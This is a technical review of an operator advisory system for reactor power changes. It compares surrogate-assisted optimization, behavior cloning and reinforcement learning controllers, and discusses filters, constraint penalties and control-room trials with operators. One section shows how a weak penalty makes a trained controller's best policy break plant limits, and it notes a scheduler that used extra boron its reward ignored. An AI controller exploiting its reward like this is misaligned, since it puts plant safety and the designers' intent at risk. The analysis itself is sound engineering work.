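The tests compared the method with two alternatives. The first reuses the previous plan. The second, behavior cloning, trains a network to copy the optimizer's actions without forecasting the core's behavior. Solving the 300 problems used for training took 100 hours of computing, yet they were too few for the network to handle new cases well.

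The table shows the results for abrupt changes in the power schedule. Each gain is the reduction in cost relative to a plan that started from no rod movement and used the same number of full-solver iterations. A gain of 91% means the cost is 9% of that plan's, and −100% means it is twice as high.

| Source of the first guess | Median gain, 5 iterations | Median gain, 20 iterations | Worst of 20 runs, 5 iterations | Worst of 20 runs, 20 iterations |
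|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous plan | 31% | 21% | −265% | −355% |
| Behavior cloning | 72% | 50% | −202% | −831% |
| Surrogate, 1% of computing time | 86% | 85% | −34% | −510% |
| Surrogate, 5% of computing time | 91% | 86% | −15% | −70% |

The median gains were smaller when the goal changed instead of the schedule. After 20 iterations, they were 48% for the surrogate with 5% of the computing time, 33% for behavior cloning and 19% for the previous plan. The previous plan's worst run had 23 times the cost of starting from nothing, while the surrogate's worst run exceeded that baseline by only 1%.

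Beja-Battais and colleagues argue that a poor first guess can at worst slow the solver down, because the trusted physics model always makes the final refinement. With a fixed deadline, however, a slower solver produces a worse plan. In one run, even after all 20 iterations, the plan that started from the surrogate with 1% of the computing time cost six times as much as the plan that started from nothing. It seems well worth giving the quick search a full minute.

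The next table shows how many plans broke the axial offset limits.

| Source of the first guess | Before refinement | After 5 iterations | After 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rod movement | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Previous plan, made for another schedule | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Previous plan, made for another goal | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Behavior cloning | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Surrogate, 1% of computing time | 45% | 5% | 0% |
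| Surrogate, 5% of computing time | 35% | 5% | 0% |

The surrogate did better here only on the starting plan, and behavior cloning did slightly better after five iterations. If these percentages come from the same 20 runs, 5% is one run. Zero failures in 20 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Minutes for a plan, seconds for advice

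In the earlier example, the dispatcher calls at 13:45 and the ramp starts at 14:00. If the surrogate search takes a minute and each iteration takes about a minute, five iterations would finish at about 13:51, ten at 13:56 and twenty at 14:06. Because of the 5 to 15 minute delay, an injection has to start between 13:45 and 13:55 to take effect at 14:00. The surrogate helps because most of its gain is available after five iterations. However, the ten-iteration plan, the first that met the limits in every run, would come slightly too late for the first injection.

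Dupré and Grossetête report that new advice takes a few seconds, but this probably refers to a smaller calculation than the 24-hour plan, which has 144 rod speeds. In *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, a study from October, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) looked only 30 minutes ahead and chose three injection flows, one for every ten minutes. The hardest cases took up to a minute to solve, but on average a simulated 48-hour run took 312 seconds on one processor core and produced about 300 solutions, or roughly one a second.

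If OAPS calculates its real-time commands this way, it could plausibly give advice within seconds. But until the 24-hour plan is ready, following that advice could keep the axial offset on target and still leave the plant needing more dilution later than the pumps can deliver.

The October study also tested a way to remove most of the optimization. It trained networks by behavior cloning on about 115,000 solutions, compared with 300 in April, which was practical because each short problem is quick to solve. The best design processed slow quantities such as xenon, fast ones such as power, and the turbine schedule separately before combining them. In 500 two-day runs similar to its training data, it kept the axial offset within limits 97.4% of the time. The value being minimized was 7% higher than with the optimizer, and the runs finished 15 times faster.

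The networks performed poorly when the schedule changed in an unfamiliar way. In 175 further runs, the planned power change reversed direction at short notice, a situation this kind of advisor has to handle. The best network's cost rose to nearly three times the optimizer's, and only about a quarter of the runs stayed within limits.

Beja-Battais and colleagues then added a check that simulates each proposed set of injections over the next 30 minutes and calls the optimizer if the axial offset would leave its limits. With this check, 99.9% of the familiar runs and 98.6% of the reversals stayed within limits. The optimizer ran at only 1.6% and 3.1% of the time steps, respectively, so the combined system was 6.8 and 4.8 times as fast as the optimizer alone. The optimizer alone stayed within limits in 100% of runs because the test sets contained only power changes that it could complete within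 limits.

### Studies outside Framatome

Researchers in China and South Korea are developing similar advisors. In *Research on Fast Search Method of Rod Position in Peak Load Regulation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the axial offset from eight kinds of plant data, such as power and rod positions, and five calculated distributions of fuel burnup and neutron-absorbing fission products. The measurements came from 26 load-following episodes during one fuel cycle at a Chinese M310 reactor. To predict each episode, they trained the network on the other 25. In nine episodes, the average absolute error was 0.6 points, and 95% of errors lay between −1.7 and +1.6 points. Each prediction took about 40 milliseconds.

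A search program then used the network to choose rod positions. In two episodes, its choices were within three steps of the positions the operators had used. The program's target was the axial offset measured in the same episode, so it recovered what the operators had done, and the test could not show whether a different plan would have been better. Training on the other 25 episodes also used data from later in the fuel cycle, which a real advisor would not have. Even so, the test provides stronger evidence about forecasting accuracy than one in which a simulator supplies both the training data and the correct answer.

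In *Generating Daily Load-Following Operation Scenarios by using Pre-trained Reinforcement Learning*, Bang and Kim (2026) prepared rod schedules for a simulated APR1400, a large South Korean reactor. They first trained a network on schedules that had passed a screening test, then improved it by trial and error. The final schedule kept the axial imbalance below 20 points, within the safety limit of 30, over a day at full power and three daily cycles down to half power. The rods move at constant speed during each ramp, so operators could carry out the schedule under existing procedures.

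Bang and Kim's reward depended only on the axial imbalance. As training went on, the program moved the rods less and relied more on boron, although Bang and Kim wanted to minimize boron use. They had left boron out of the reward so that a good score on one quantity would not hide a bad score on another, but they plan to add it. The two OAPS cost functions show the same trade-off between axial balance and boron.

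Kwon, Park and Zee (2026), in *Development Strategy for a Hybrid Load-Following Simulation System*, describe a design that, like Framatome's, uses a neural network to forecast and a separate algorithm to choose actions. They rejected a purely neural design because a network's output may violate hard limits, such as the required overlap between groups of rods. They have not yet published performance results, and their first version holds boron constant.

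### What the simulated plant leaves out

In simulation, engineers can run two strategies on an identical core, and do so more often than any plant could. For each type of network, the October study ran 500 two-day tests on each of 20 separately trained copies, or about 55 years of operation. The tests also revealed the failures on late reversals without putting a plant at risk.

The main weakness is that the same equations are often used both to make the forecast and to simulate the plant. This is true of the April and October studies, so their tests cannot detect errors in the equations. In the April model, for example, the boron concentration instantly takes whatever value balances the core, and only the axial offset is limited. A plan could therefore pass the test while requiring dilution faster than the pumps can manage. The October model includes the pump limits and the delay, but both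 models divide the core into six horizontal slices and cannot represent an imbalance between its left and right sides. The October safety check can likewise catch only breaches that the model predicts, as Beja-Battais and colleagues acknowledge.

In their tests of the three OAPS strategies, Dupré and Grossetête do not say how much their simulator differs from the model inside OAPS. Engineers can test how such a difference affects the advice by changing the simulated plant's coefficients while leaving the advisor's model unchanged, but none of the Framatome studies described here reports doing so.

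The choice of scenarios also favors the advisor. Two of the three OAPS tests take place at the beginning of the fuel cycle, when dilution is easiest, and none of the three includes a schedule change halfway through a ramp.

Real instruments are less accurate than simulated ones. Ma and colleagues report that operators in China often cannot strictly follow their prepared plans because the calculated and measured axial offsets disagree. They give three causes: errors in the physics software, differences between the planned and actual condition of the core, and neutron detectors that can be less accurate away from full power, where engineers usually calibrate them. If the reading is wrong by 1 point, a plan that uses the full 5-point band may put the core outside it.

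The simulated operators also act on advice immediately. Suppose that OAPS recommends dilution at 10 kg/s and the operator, busy with an alarm, starts ten minutes late. By then, the plant has received 6 tonnes less water than planned. With 250 tonnes of coolant at 1,000 ppm, the boron concentration is about 24 ppm too high, which in the illustrative core moves the axial offset by 2.4 points, almost half the permitted deviation. Random delays and partial doses would be easy to add to a simulation, though choosing realistic ones requires data from operators. Framatome's 2023 simulator trial involved two certified operators, but it covered only the standard strategy.

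## Simulation tests of controllers trained by reinforcement learning

The networks in Framatome's October study learned by copying an optimizer's answers. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by trying actions in a simulator, receiving a numerical score after each one, and gradually favoring the actions that score well.

Reinforcement learning, like model predictive control, searches for actions that meet a written goal. OAPS starts a new search whenever measurements arrive, whereas a reinforcement learning program does its searching in training, before the controller reaches the plant. Training often takes a million or more simulated steps. The resulting controller is a fixed formula, usually a small neural network, that converts the latest readings into an action within milliseconds.

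A trained network is fast, but it gives only the next action, whereas OAPS can show operators its forecast for the coming hours. Engineers could produce a similar forecast by running the network in a simulator, but they would again need a fast model of the core, and the network would not check the forecast against the limits.

### State, action, reward and policy

Four terms describe the method:

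- The state is the condition of the plant, such as its power, temperatures and xenon. The controller usually sees only the measured part, called the observation.
- The action is what the controller can change, such as a rod position.
- The reward is the score for one step. It plays the same role as the cost function in OAPS, except that higher is better.
- The policy is the rule that chooses an action from the observation. Training adjusts this rule.

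Training aims to maximize the expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count in training. With one step a minute and γ = 0.99, a reward five hours away counts only 5% as much as an immediate one, so the xenon peak that follows a reduction in reactor power would have almost no effect on training. With γ = 0.999, the same reward counts 74% as much.

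These controllers normally stop learning when training ends. In the fusion study *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, the trained policy runs as a fixed feedback law during the tests.

### One training loop: control drums in a microreactor

Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues (2024), in *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs to position the control drums of a simulated 4 MW reactor based on Westinghouse's eVinci design. Control drums are rotating cylinders with a neutron absorber on one side, placed at the edge of the core. This core has twelve drums, which move in pairs, so the program chooses six angles.

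The program has two goals. The multiplication factor k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to the next, inverted so that growth means k above 1, should equal exactly 1, and the six sectors of the core should produce equal power. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{f_1 + f_2 + f_3}$$

$$f_1 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left|P_i - \tfrac{1}{6}\right|, \qquad f_2 = |k - 1|, \qquad f_3 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(P_i - \bar P)^2}$$

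P is the fraction of the core's power that a sector produces, and P̄ is its average over the six sectors. The first term is the average deviation from an equal share, the second is the error in k, and the third is the standard deviation of the six shares, which is more sensitive to large deviations. The reward increases as these errors decrease.

One pass through the training loop works as follows:

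1. The simulation starts with fresh fuel and random values for k and the sector powers.
2. The policy picks six angles, each a whole number of degrees from 0 to 180. There are about 35 trillion combinations.
3. A surrogate model predicts the resulting k and sector powers.
4. The program calculates the reward. Suppose k is off by 0.001, one sector produces 17% of the power and the others produce 16.6% each. The reward is then about 278. Halving the error in k would raise it to about 322.
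5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for fuel that has been in use for two years and then four years.
6. After about 6,000 steps across 20 processors, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with above-average results become more likely.

For the later fuel ages, the researchers changed the reward to the average of the scores so far minus their standard deviation. Otherwise, the program could have raised its total by concentrating on the easiest fuel age.

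Training took 1.2 million steps and about an hour. Of the two algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy, performed better. It brought k to within 10 pcm of 1 (1 pcm is 0.00001). The power tilt, the ratio of the hottest sector's power to the average, was about 1.002, against a limit of 1.02. The trained policy needed about 0.025 seconds per action.

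The other algorithm, advantage actor-critic, failed on the two-year-old fuel, leaving k about 500 pcm too low and the tilt ratio at 1.027, above the limit of 1.02. Radaideh and colleagues used the tilt ratio only to monitor results, so the reward did not include this limit.

The 10 pcm figure seems to come from the surrogate, whose average error in k was about 80 pcm, so the real error could be several times larger. The task was also static, since the program chose three sets of drum angles for moments years apart and never had to follow a change in power. Radaideh and colleagues acknowledge that any nuclear engineer already knows the solution, turning the drums symmetrically, though the program found it from the reward alone.

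### Planning power and maintenance together

In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning for monthly planning of power output and pump maintenance at a 280 MW reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. Each month, the policy sets hourly power targets and decides whether to stop the plant for pump work. It has to balance grid demand against pump wear, which is faster when power changes.

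No such plant exists, so the researchers used a detailed simulator called SAM in its place. Because SAM is too slow for training the controller, they trained a surrogate on SAM's results and then a second, simpler surrogate on the first. The second surrogate simulates five years of operation in about a second. During operation, the system corrects the first surrogate with measurements from the simulated plant, which makes the system a digital twin.

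In a simulated one-year run that started with worn pumps, the policy stopped the plant for maintenance after one month. Its maintenance schedule was not compared with a conventional one in this run. The digital twin's average error in core power was below 1%, but this does not show whether the policy's decisions were good.

### Load following against conventional controllers

Load-following studies usually compare the learned controller with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It calculates its action from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing.

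*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem et al., 2025) compares a PPO-trained controller with a PID controller on Holos-Quad, a gas-cooled microreactor design with eight control drums. The reactor model treats the core as a single point but includes temperature feedback and xenon. In short power changes, the trained policy followed the requested power more closely than PID did.

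In 300-minute runs, where xenon becomes important, PID was more accurate than the learned policy. The policy still stayed within 1% of the requested power, even though it was trained only on short runs. PID's advantage probably comes from its accumulated-error term, which keeps adjusting the action until a slow drift disappears. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports that adding such a term improved a trained policy for a fusion device.

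Tunkle and colleagues added random noise to the power measurements. The trained policies had smaller errors than PID controllers and moved the control drums less. A group of cooperating policies learned to control each drum separately while keeping the core symmetric, which a single policy could not learn to do.

Ibrahim and Lim (2025), in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, object that most earlier studies compared reinforcement learning with a default PID controller or with nothing. They used an automated search to tune two controllers over many scenarios: a PID controller and a fuzzy-logic controller, which follows graded if-then rules. They then tested both against a reinforcement-learning policy trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm. The tests included sudden load changes, noisy sensors, drifting plant parameters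 and cascading faults.

The trained policy met every limit, while the conventional controllers broke some in the most severe cases. When all three controllers stayed within limits, the policy followed the load better and moved the valve less. Each result comes from a single run, and the sensor noise consisted of fixed sine waves, not random errors.

The plant model is a more serious limitation. The policy controls only the turbine valve, and Ibrahim and Lim set the temperature feedback and all external changes in reactivity to zero. In the basic model, the reactor therefore stays at constant power whatever the valve does. The simulations give useful evidence about turbine control under disturbances, but little evidence about xenon or axial offset.

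### When breaking a limit is the best policy

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the plant breaks it. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, use a reward of the form

$$r = -(d - p)^2 - \lambda C$$

Here d is the power demanded, p is the power supplied, C is the number of limits broken at that step, and λ is the penalty for each.

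Suppose a plant must stay at or above 65% of full power to respect a temperature limit. If the requested power is 60%, stopping at 65% leaves an error of 5 points, which scores −25 at every step. Going down to 60% leaves no error, so the only deduction is the penalty for breaking the limit. The table gives the score per step for two requests and two penalties.

| Power requested | Stop at 65%, limit kept | Follow the request, λ = 10 | Follow the request, λ = 30 |
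|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −25 | −10 | −30 |
| 55% | −100 | −10 | −30 |

With a penalty of 10, breaking the limit is the best policy for both requests, so better training would only make the program break it more reliably. A penalty of 30 solves the problem at 60% but not at 55%, and a designer who tested only the smaller power cut would miss the failure at 55%.

A penalty that grows with the size of the breach has a different weakness. If the plant goes x points past the limit in the first case and the penalty is wx², the best policy minimizes (5 − x)² + wx², which gives x = 5/(1 + w). With w = 9, the plant goes half a point past the limit, and no finite w reduces the breach to zero. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) reports the same problem for a chemical reactor, where even the optimal policy may break a limit slightly if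 the constraints are soft.

Sun and colleagues showed the effect of the weight in a simulated 320 MW fluoride-salt reactor with two temperature limits in the secondary salt circuit. They trained PPO with five fixed penalties and tested the policies on 30 power schedules.

| Penalty weight λ | Share of time in breach |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.39% |
| 0.4 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 0.49% |
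| Learned during training | 0.15% |

At the lowest weight, 0.1, breaking the limits was probably the best policy. Sun and colleagues scored all the policies with a weight of 1, and the one trained at 0.1 lost about 1,600 points. Breaking both limits for 37% of a 2,250-step run would account for roughly all of that loss. With a weight of 0.1, the same breaches would lose only about 160 points. The policy with learned weights lost about 250 points, nearly all because it did not fully meet demand when doing so would have broken a limit.

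Sun and colleagues deliberately chose the low weights for comparison. None of the reactor studies described here reports a program that exploited an unforeseen loophole in its reward. The closest case is Bang and Kim's scheduler, which used more boron because its reward did not include boron use.

### Constrained training

The last row of the table comes from constrained training, in which the program learns the penalty weights as well as the policy. Both weights start at zero. Each weight rises whenever the policy breaks the corresponding limit more often than the designers allow, and it never falls. The weights change more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to each increase.

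The designers' target is a probability: the plant should stay within its limits for a whole run with at least a chosen likelihood. The method relies on the inequality

$$\Pr(\text{no breach in the run}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{t}\sum_{k}\Pr(\text{limit } k \text{ broken at step } t)$$

If the program found a policy that kept the double sum at 0.05, the plant would complete at least 95% of runs without a breach, but training does not guarantee that it will find one. A breach rate of 0.15% over 2,250 steps means more than three breaches per run on average. This makes the right-hand side of the inequality negative, so it gives no useful lower bound on the share of runs without a breach. Most runs could still be free of breaches if the breaches were concentrated in a few. Sun and colleagues place their method in the category "constraint satisfaction encouraged", which fits a method that tends to satisfy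 its constraints but does not guarantee it.

In their final test, the researchers moved a newly trained policy from the surrogate to the full SAM simulator. The policy followed demand closely until a temperature approached its limit. Its power commands then began to oscillate and disturbed the rest of the plant, even though the researchers had restricted how much the command could change at each step. They suspect the surrogate was the cause, because it was trained only on smooth power changes and so had not learned how the plant responds to abrupt ones.

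### Filters that correct unsafe actions

The third approach leaves the policy alone and checks its output. Dave, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, describe one such filter, called a reference governor. It receives a requested power r and sends the plant a permitted power v:

$$v_k = v_{k-1} + \kappa\,(r_k - v_{k-1}), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1$$

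The governor simulates what would happen if the plant held the new setting for a long time, and uses the largest κ that keeps every constrained quantity within its limits. It accepts the request in full when κ is 1 and refuses it when κ is 0. If the plant is at 100%, the request is 60% and the lowest safe setting is 65%, then κ is 35/40, or 0.875.

If the previous setting was safe to hold indefinitely, the governor always has a safe option because it can keep that setting. Its forecast can also allow for disturbances up to a specified size. This guarantee depends on the model being accurate and the disturbances staying within that size.

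Lim and colleagues' governor reduced a power request to keep a salt temperature below 890 K, but the simulated plant still exceeded the limit because the surrogate model slightly underestimated the temperature during the power change. Dave and colleagues intend the governor to keep routine operation within limits, not to replace the protection system.

The safety check in Framatome's October study is also a filter, but it has no setting known to be safe indefinitely, so Beja-Battais and colleagues do not claim that a safe option will always exist. They also tested power requests that even the optimizer could not follow within the limits. On reversals of this kind, the networks alone exceeded the limits by 10 to 24 times as much as the optimizer did. With the filter, they exceeded the limits by about as much as the optimizer.

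A network's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it needs a filter. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) compared two versions of its best design across 1,000 simulated runs. The version that copied the optimizer more accurately and had the lower cost broke the limits in 4.7% of runs, and the other in 2.2%. When either network supplied only a first guess for the optimizer, all runs stayed within limits, but the saving in computing time fell to about 15%.

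### The case for learned control and the reply

A controller's computing speed matters most when the plant changes quickly. On the EXL-50U fusion device, a trained policy matched PID's millimeter-scale accuracy in positioning the plasma while using less control voltage, in tests that ran each controller for a tenth of a second. An advisor like OAPS, which prompts operators only every ten minutes, gains little from answering in milliseconds. Beja-Battais and colleagues instead want speed because the computers built into plant equipment have much less memory and processing power than a workstation.

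Supporters also point out that one policy can pursue many goals. Lim and colleagues' policy, for example, addresses both grid demand and pump wear. A single PID loop controls only one quantity, but model predictive control can also handle several goals, and an engineer can change its cost function without retraining. In a trained policy, limits are easier to change than goals. Sun and colleagues' policy took the current temperature limits as inputs and adapted when they changed during a run.

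Another argument for reinforcement learning is that it avoids the work of building an accurate plant model. Tunkle and colleagues cite commercial cooling systems where it cut energy use by 9–13% and a physics model would have been impractical. But the reactor policies described here were all trained in simulators, so they still depended on a model. The oscillations Sun and colleagues reported show how an error in that model can carry over into the policy.

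Control engineers can also question the choice of baseline. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) notes that several reinforcement learning studies report better tracking than fixed-gain PID. A fixed-gain controller uses the same settings at every power level, but a reactor responds differently at each, so engineers often vary the settings. Filtering the measurements can also make PID less sensitive to noise.

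Ibrahim and Lim answered part of this objection by tuning their conventional controllers, but they deliberately left out model predictive control, the method that OAPS uses. Framatome's imitation studies come closest to a comparison with that method. In those studies, the optimizer achieved a lower cost than the networks, but the networks were faster.

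## Experiments with operators in control room simulators

Experiments with people in simulated control rooms can test whether OAPS reduces the burden on operators and whether operators notice when its advice is wrong. Framatome's simulations could not answer these questions because they had no human operator, and Framatome has published almost no other data on either one. There is more data on other control room aids, although few of those studies involve licensed operators.

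### The OAPS trials

A full-scope simulator is a replica of a control room driven by a model of the whole plant. In 2021, Framatome's development team tried the standard axial offset strategy on one of the company's simulators. In 2023, two certified operators tried it at DIPDE, an engineering division of EDF, on a simulator of EDF's N4 reactor design.

Dupré and Grossetête write that these trials "validated" the strategy, but they report no workload ratings, response times or error data, and no comparison with the same people working without OAPS.

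The 2021 trial could show that the software works with a detailed plant model, but the software's developers already knew what every number on the screen meant, so the 2023 trial was a better test of the display. A display that confuses one operator in three has a 56% chance of confusing at least one of two operators, while a display that confuses one in twenty has only a 10% chance.

Two operators' success is harder to generalize. Even if both completed every power change without a mistake, the share of operators who would fail could be as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. If the two worked together as a crew, the trial provides only one independent observation.

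Framatome nevertheless promises in its product sheet to "eliminate operator burden" during power changes. OAPS calculates volumes and flow rates for the operator, so some reduction is plausible. But it also adds work, because the operator has to read, judge and carry out each new prompt, and a 50-minute descent to half power could bring five of them. Only a comparison of workload with and without OAPS would show which effect is larger.

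### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*). A primary operator might read an axial offset of +2 points, understand that xenon is causing it and expect it to reach the limit within two hours. OAPS displays the projection, so an operator could correctly answer a question about the next hour without understanding the cause.

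The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a standard workload questionnaire. After a task, the operator rates six aspects of it, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and researchers combine the ratings into one score. The combined score alone may not show which ratings changed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on systems that show users some of their inner workings. In one experiment, workload rose mainly on the physical demand scale. The researchers suspected that participants were rating the extra text they had to read.

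The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) also relies on the operator's own ratings. Its score is

$$SA = U - (D - S)$$

where U is how well the operator understands the situation, D is the demand on their attention and S is the attention they can supply. With ratings from 1 to 7, an operator who answers 6 for understanding, 5 for demand and 4 for supply scores 5. Someone who has confidently misread the plant can give exactly the same answers. For this reason, van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure confidence in one's awareness more than awareness itself.

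Freezing the simulator and asking participants questions gives a more objective measure. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, paused the simulator three times in each 20-minute run at Idaho National Laboratory. They asked which of seven quantities were out of range and what had happened in the previous three minutes. Participants averaged 6.92 out of 7 on the first question, which left little room for differences between conditions. They scored lowest under manual control, at 6.83, but this may only mean that the question was harder, because the right answer was "nothing is out of range" when the process was stable.

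Eye trackers record where people look and for how long. A long gaze may mean that a person is thinking hard or has more to read. *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity*, an experiment with 21 graduate students at the University of South China, recorded eye positions 100 times a second during simulated accidents. Different parts of a procedure brought up different screens, so the recordings reflected the layout of the displays as well as the difficulty of the task.

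Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict SART scores from factors such as training quality and stress, with an average error of 13.8%. Such a model could track situation awareness without stopping the simulator, but its predictions have the same weaknesses as the SART questionnaire.

Researchers also measure performance through response times, missed alarms and time spent outside limits. These results are harder to dispute, but they do not show why a crew did well. Operators could hold the axial offset by following advice they do not understand. A good trial of OAPS would combine performance data with questions about causes, asked while the simulation is frozen, such as why the next injection is fresh water.

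### Experiments with licensed operators

The most detailed evidence comes from the Halden project, an international research program based in Norway. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which tested whether operators work better when they can see what an automatic system is doing.

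In the first two, the displays showed the activity of individual controllers, interlocks and protections, partly next to the equipment they acted on. Crews also received spoken messages about what the automation was doing. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, this extra information helped crews respond faster to plant upsets and detect more deviations, and they rated the work as less complex. Their self-rated situation awareness improved only when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. The summary does not report the size of these effects.

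The third experiment used automation that carried out procedures across the whole plant during a cold start-up. Two extra displays showed the automation's current step, alerts and past actions. Crews with these displays did not report lower workload or better awareness, and they handled upsets no better. They also detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites a 2009 Halden experiment as evidence that such information can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Distraction would explain the missed deviations in the third experiment, but overload is a less certain explanation because the crews' workload ratings did not change.

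OAPS shares features with both kinds of automation. It leaves every action to the operator, but its 24-hour plan covers much more than a single controller does. The third experiment is a reason to check whether operators who study the OAPS forecast pay less attention to the rest of the plant.

The "lumberjack" model predicts that more automation improves routine work but worsens performance after the automation fails, as a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this prediction with expert operators in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Critics said the study may have been too small to detect it and measured situation awareness poorly. They also wanted the study to directly compare periods when the aid worked with periods when it suddenly became unavailable.

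Idaho National Laboratory's Computerized Operator Support System (COSS) is closer to OAPS in purpose. It diagnoses faults, recommends ways to limit their effects and guides operators through the steps. *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017) describes a version built for the chemical and volume control system, the circuit through which operators inject boron and fresh water. Two licensed crews of three tried it in a simulator whose touchscreens could also reproduce the existing analog control room.

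The crews' comments exposed problems of style and operation that the designers could fix. A trial of that size is well suited to finding such problems, but the published summary reports no measured improvement in performance. *Computerized Operator Support System Phase II Development* describes an earlier demonstration in which operators responded positively and asked for more features. Their approval suggests that they would be willing to use the system, but it does not show that the system improves their decisions.

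Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017) continued this work in *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* with a fault-diagnosis program from Argonne National Laboratory. They aimed to help operators find faults earlier than conventional control rooms allow.

### Experiments with students and laboratory staff

Licensed operators are hard to recruit because of their shifts and training, as *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* explains. Many researchers use students instead. In van de Merwe and colleagues' review, 12 of the 17 studies used people without expertise in the task, and only one used nuclear operators.

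Le Blanc and colleagues invented a simple chemical plant so that they would not need licensed operators. An earlier experiment with 101 psychology students had found no difference between two intermediate forms of automation, possibly because the task overwhelmed the students. The follow-up used 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had process control experience. After a day of training, each completed four sessions, with one 20-minute run in each of four modes.

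In manual mode, participants controlled everything. In advisory mode, which the researchers call "intermediate", the software proposed actions and carried out the one the participant chose. In delegated mode, participants could hand over any of four groups of tasks. In automatic mode, they only watched unless something failed. The table shows how many seconds the process spent out of range in one-minute periods.

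| Mode | Before a change in demand | During the change | After the change | After a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Advisory | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Delegated | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The results follow the lumberjack pattern closely. Full automation cut the time out of range after a routine change by 88% but nearly tripled it after a fault. Emergency shutdowns after faults were about twice as common in automatic mode as in manual mode.

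Advisory mode most resembles OAPS, and its results are encouraging. It cut time out of range before a change by about 70%, while time out of range after a fault rose by only about a fifth. But the faults were failures of pumps or automatic control, so the experiment did not test whether people would reject bad advice. Participants' average time out of range after a fault also varied widely, from 2 seconds for the best to 35 for the worst, which is another reason for caution about trials with two people.

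It is unclear why the trade-off appeared here but not among the expert operators at Halden. Experts may recover better, or the Halden study may have missed a real effect. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether existing performance data are suitable for design decisions in complex workplaces.

The case for using students instead of operators is strongest in studies of workload. In 2012, the NRC sponsored a low-cost simulator project to study human performance in control rooms. *Novices as models of expert operators*, a summary of experiments at the NRC's test facility, found that students and experts experienced comparable mental workload when tasks were suitably adapted. Students can therefore help identify displays that are too demanding.

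To reject a recommended dilution of 12 tonnes, an operator needs some idea of the right amount. Students may accept bad advice because they lack that knowledge, while experienced operators may accept it because the system has been right for months. Researchers can learn little from an experiment with students about trust built up over months of use.

### Automation bias and miscalibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. An operator might inject the wrong amount because OAPS recommended it, or overlook a drifting axial offset because OAPS had not issued a new prompt. Either error would weaken a safety argument that relies on the operator to catch the software's mistakes.

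Bye distinguishes trust, which is the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, which depends on the system. Trust is miscalibrated when people rely on a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right. An operator who ignores good advice loses its benefit and still has to deal with the prompts.

To measure overreliance, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the aid. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), an experiment on warnings of attacks on drones, therefore recorded each participant's decision before and after they used the explanation interface. The following invented example applies this method to 100 decisions, with the aid right on 90 of them.

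| | Aid right (90 cases) | Aid wrong (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right before seeing the advice | 60 | 6 |
| Operator right after seeing the advice | 89 | 2 |

The aid raises the total number of right decisions from 66 to 91. But when the aid is wrong, the operator does worse than before, abandoning at least four of six correct judgments. Researchers who reported only overall accuracy would miss this.

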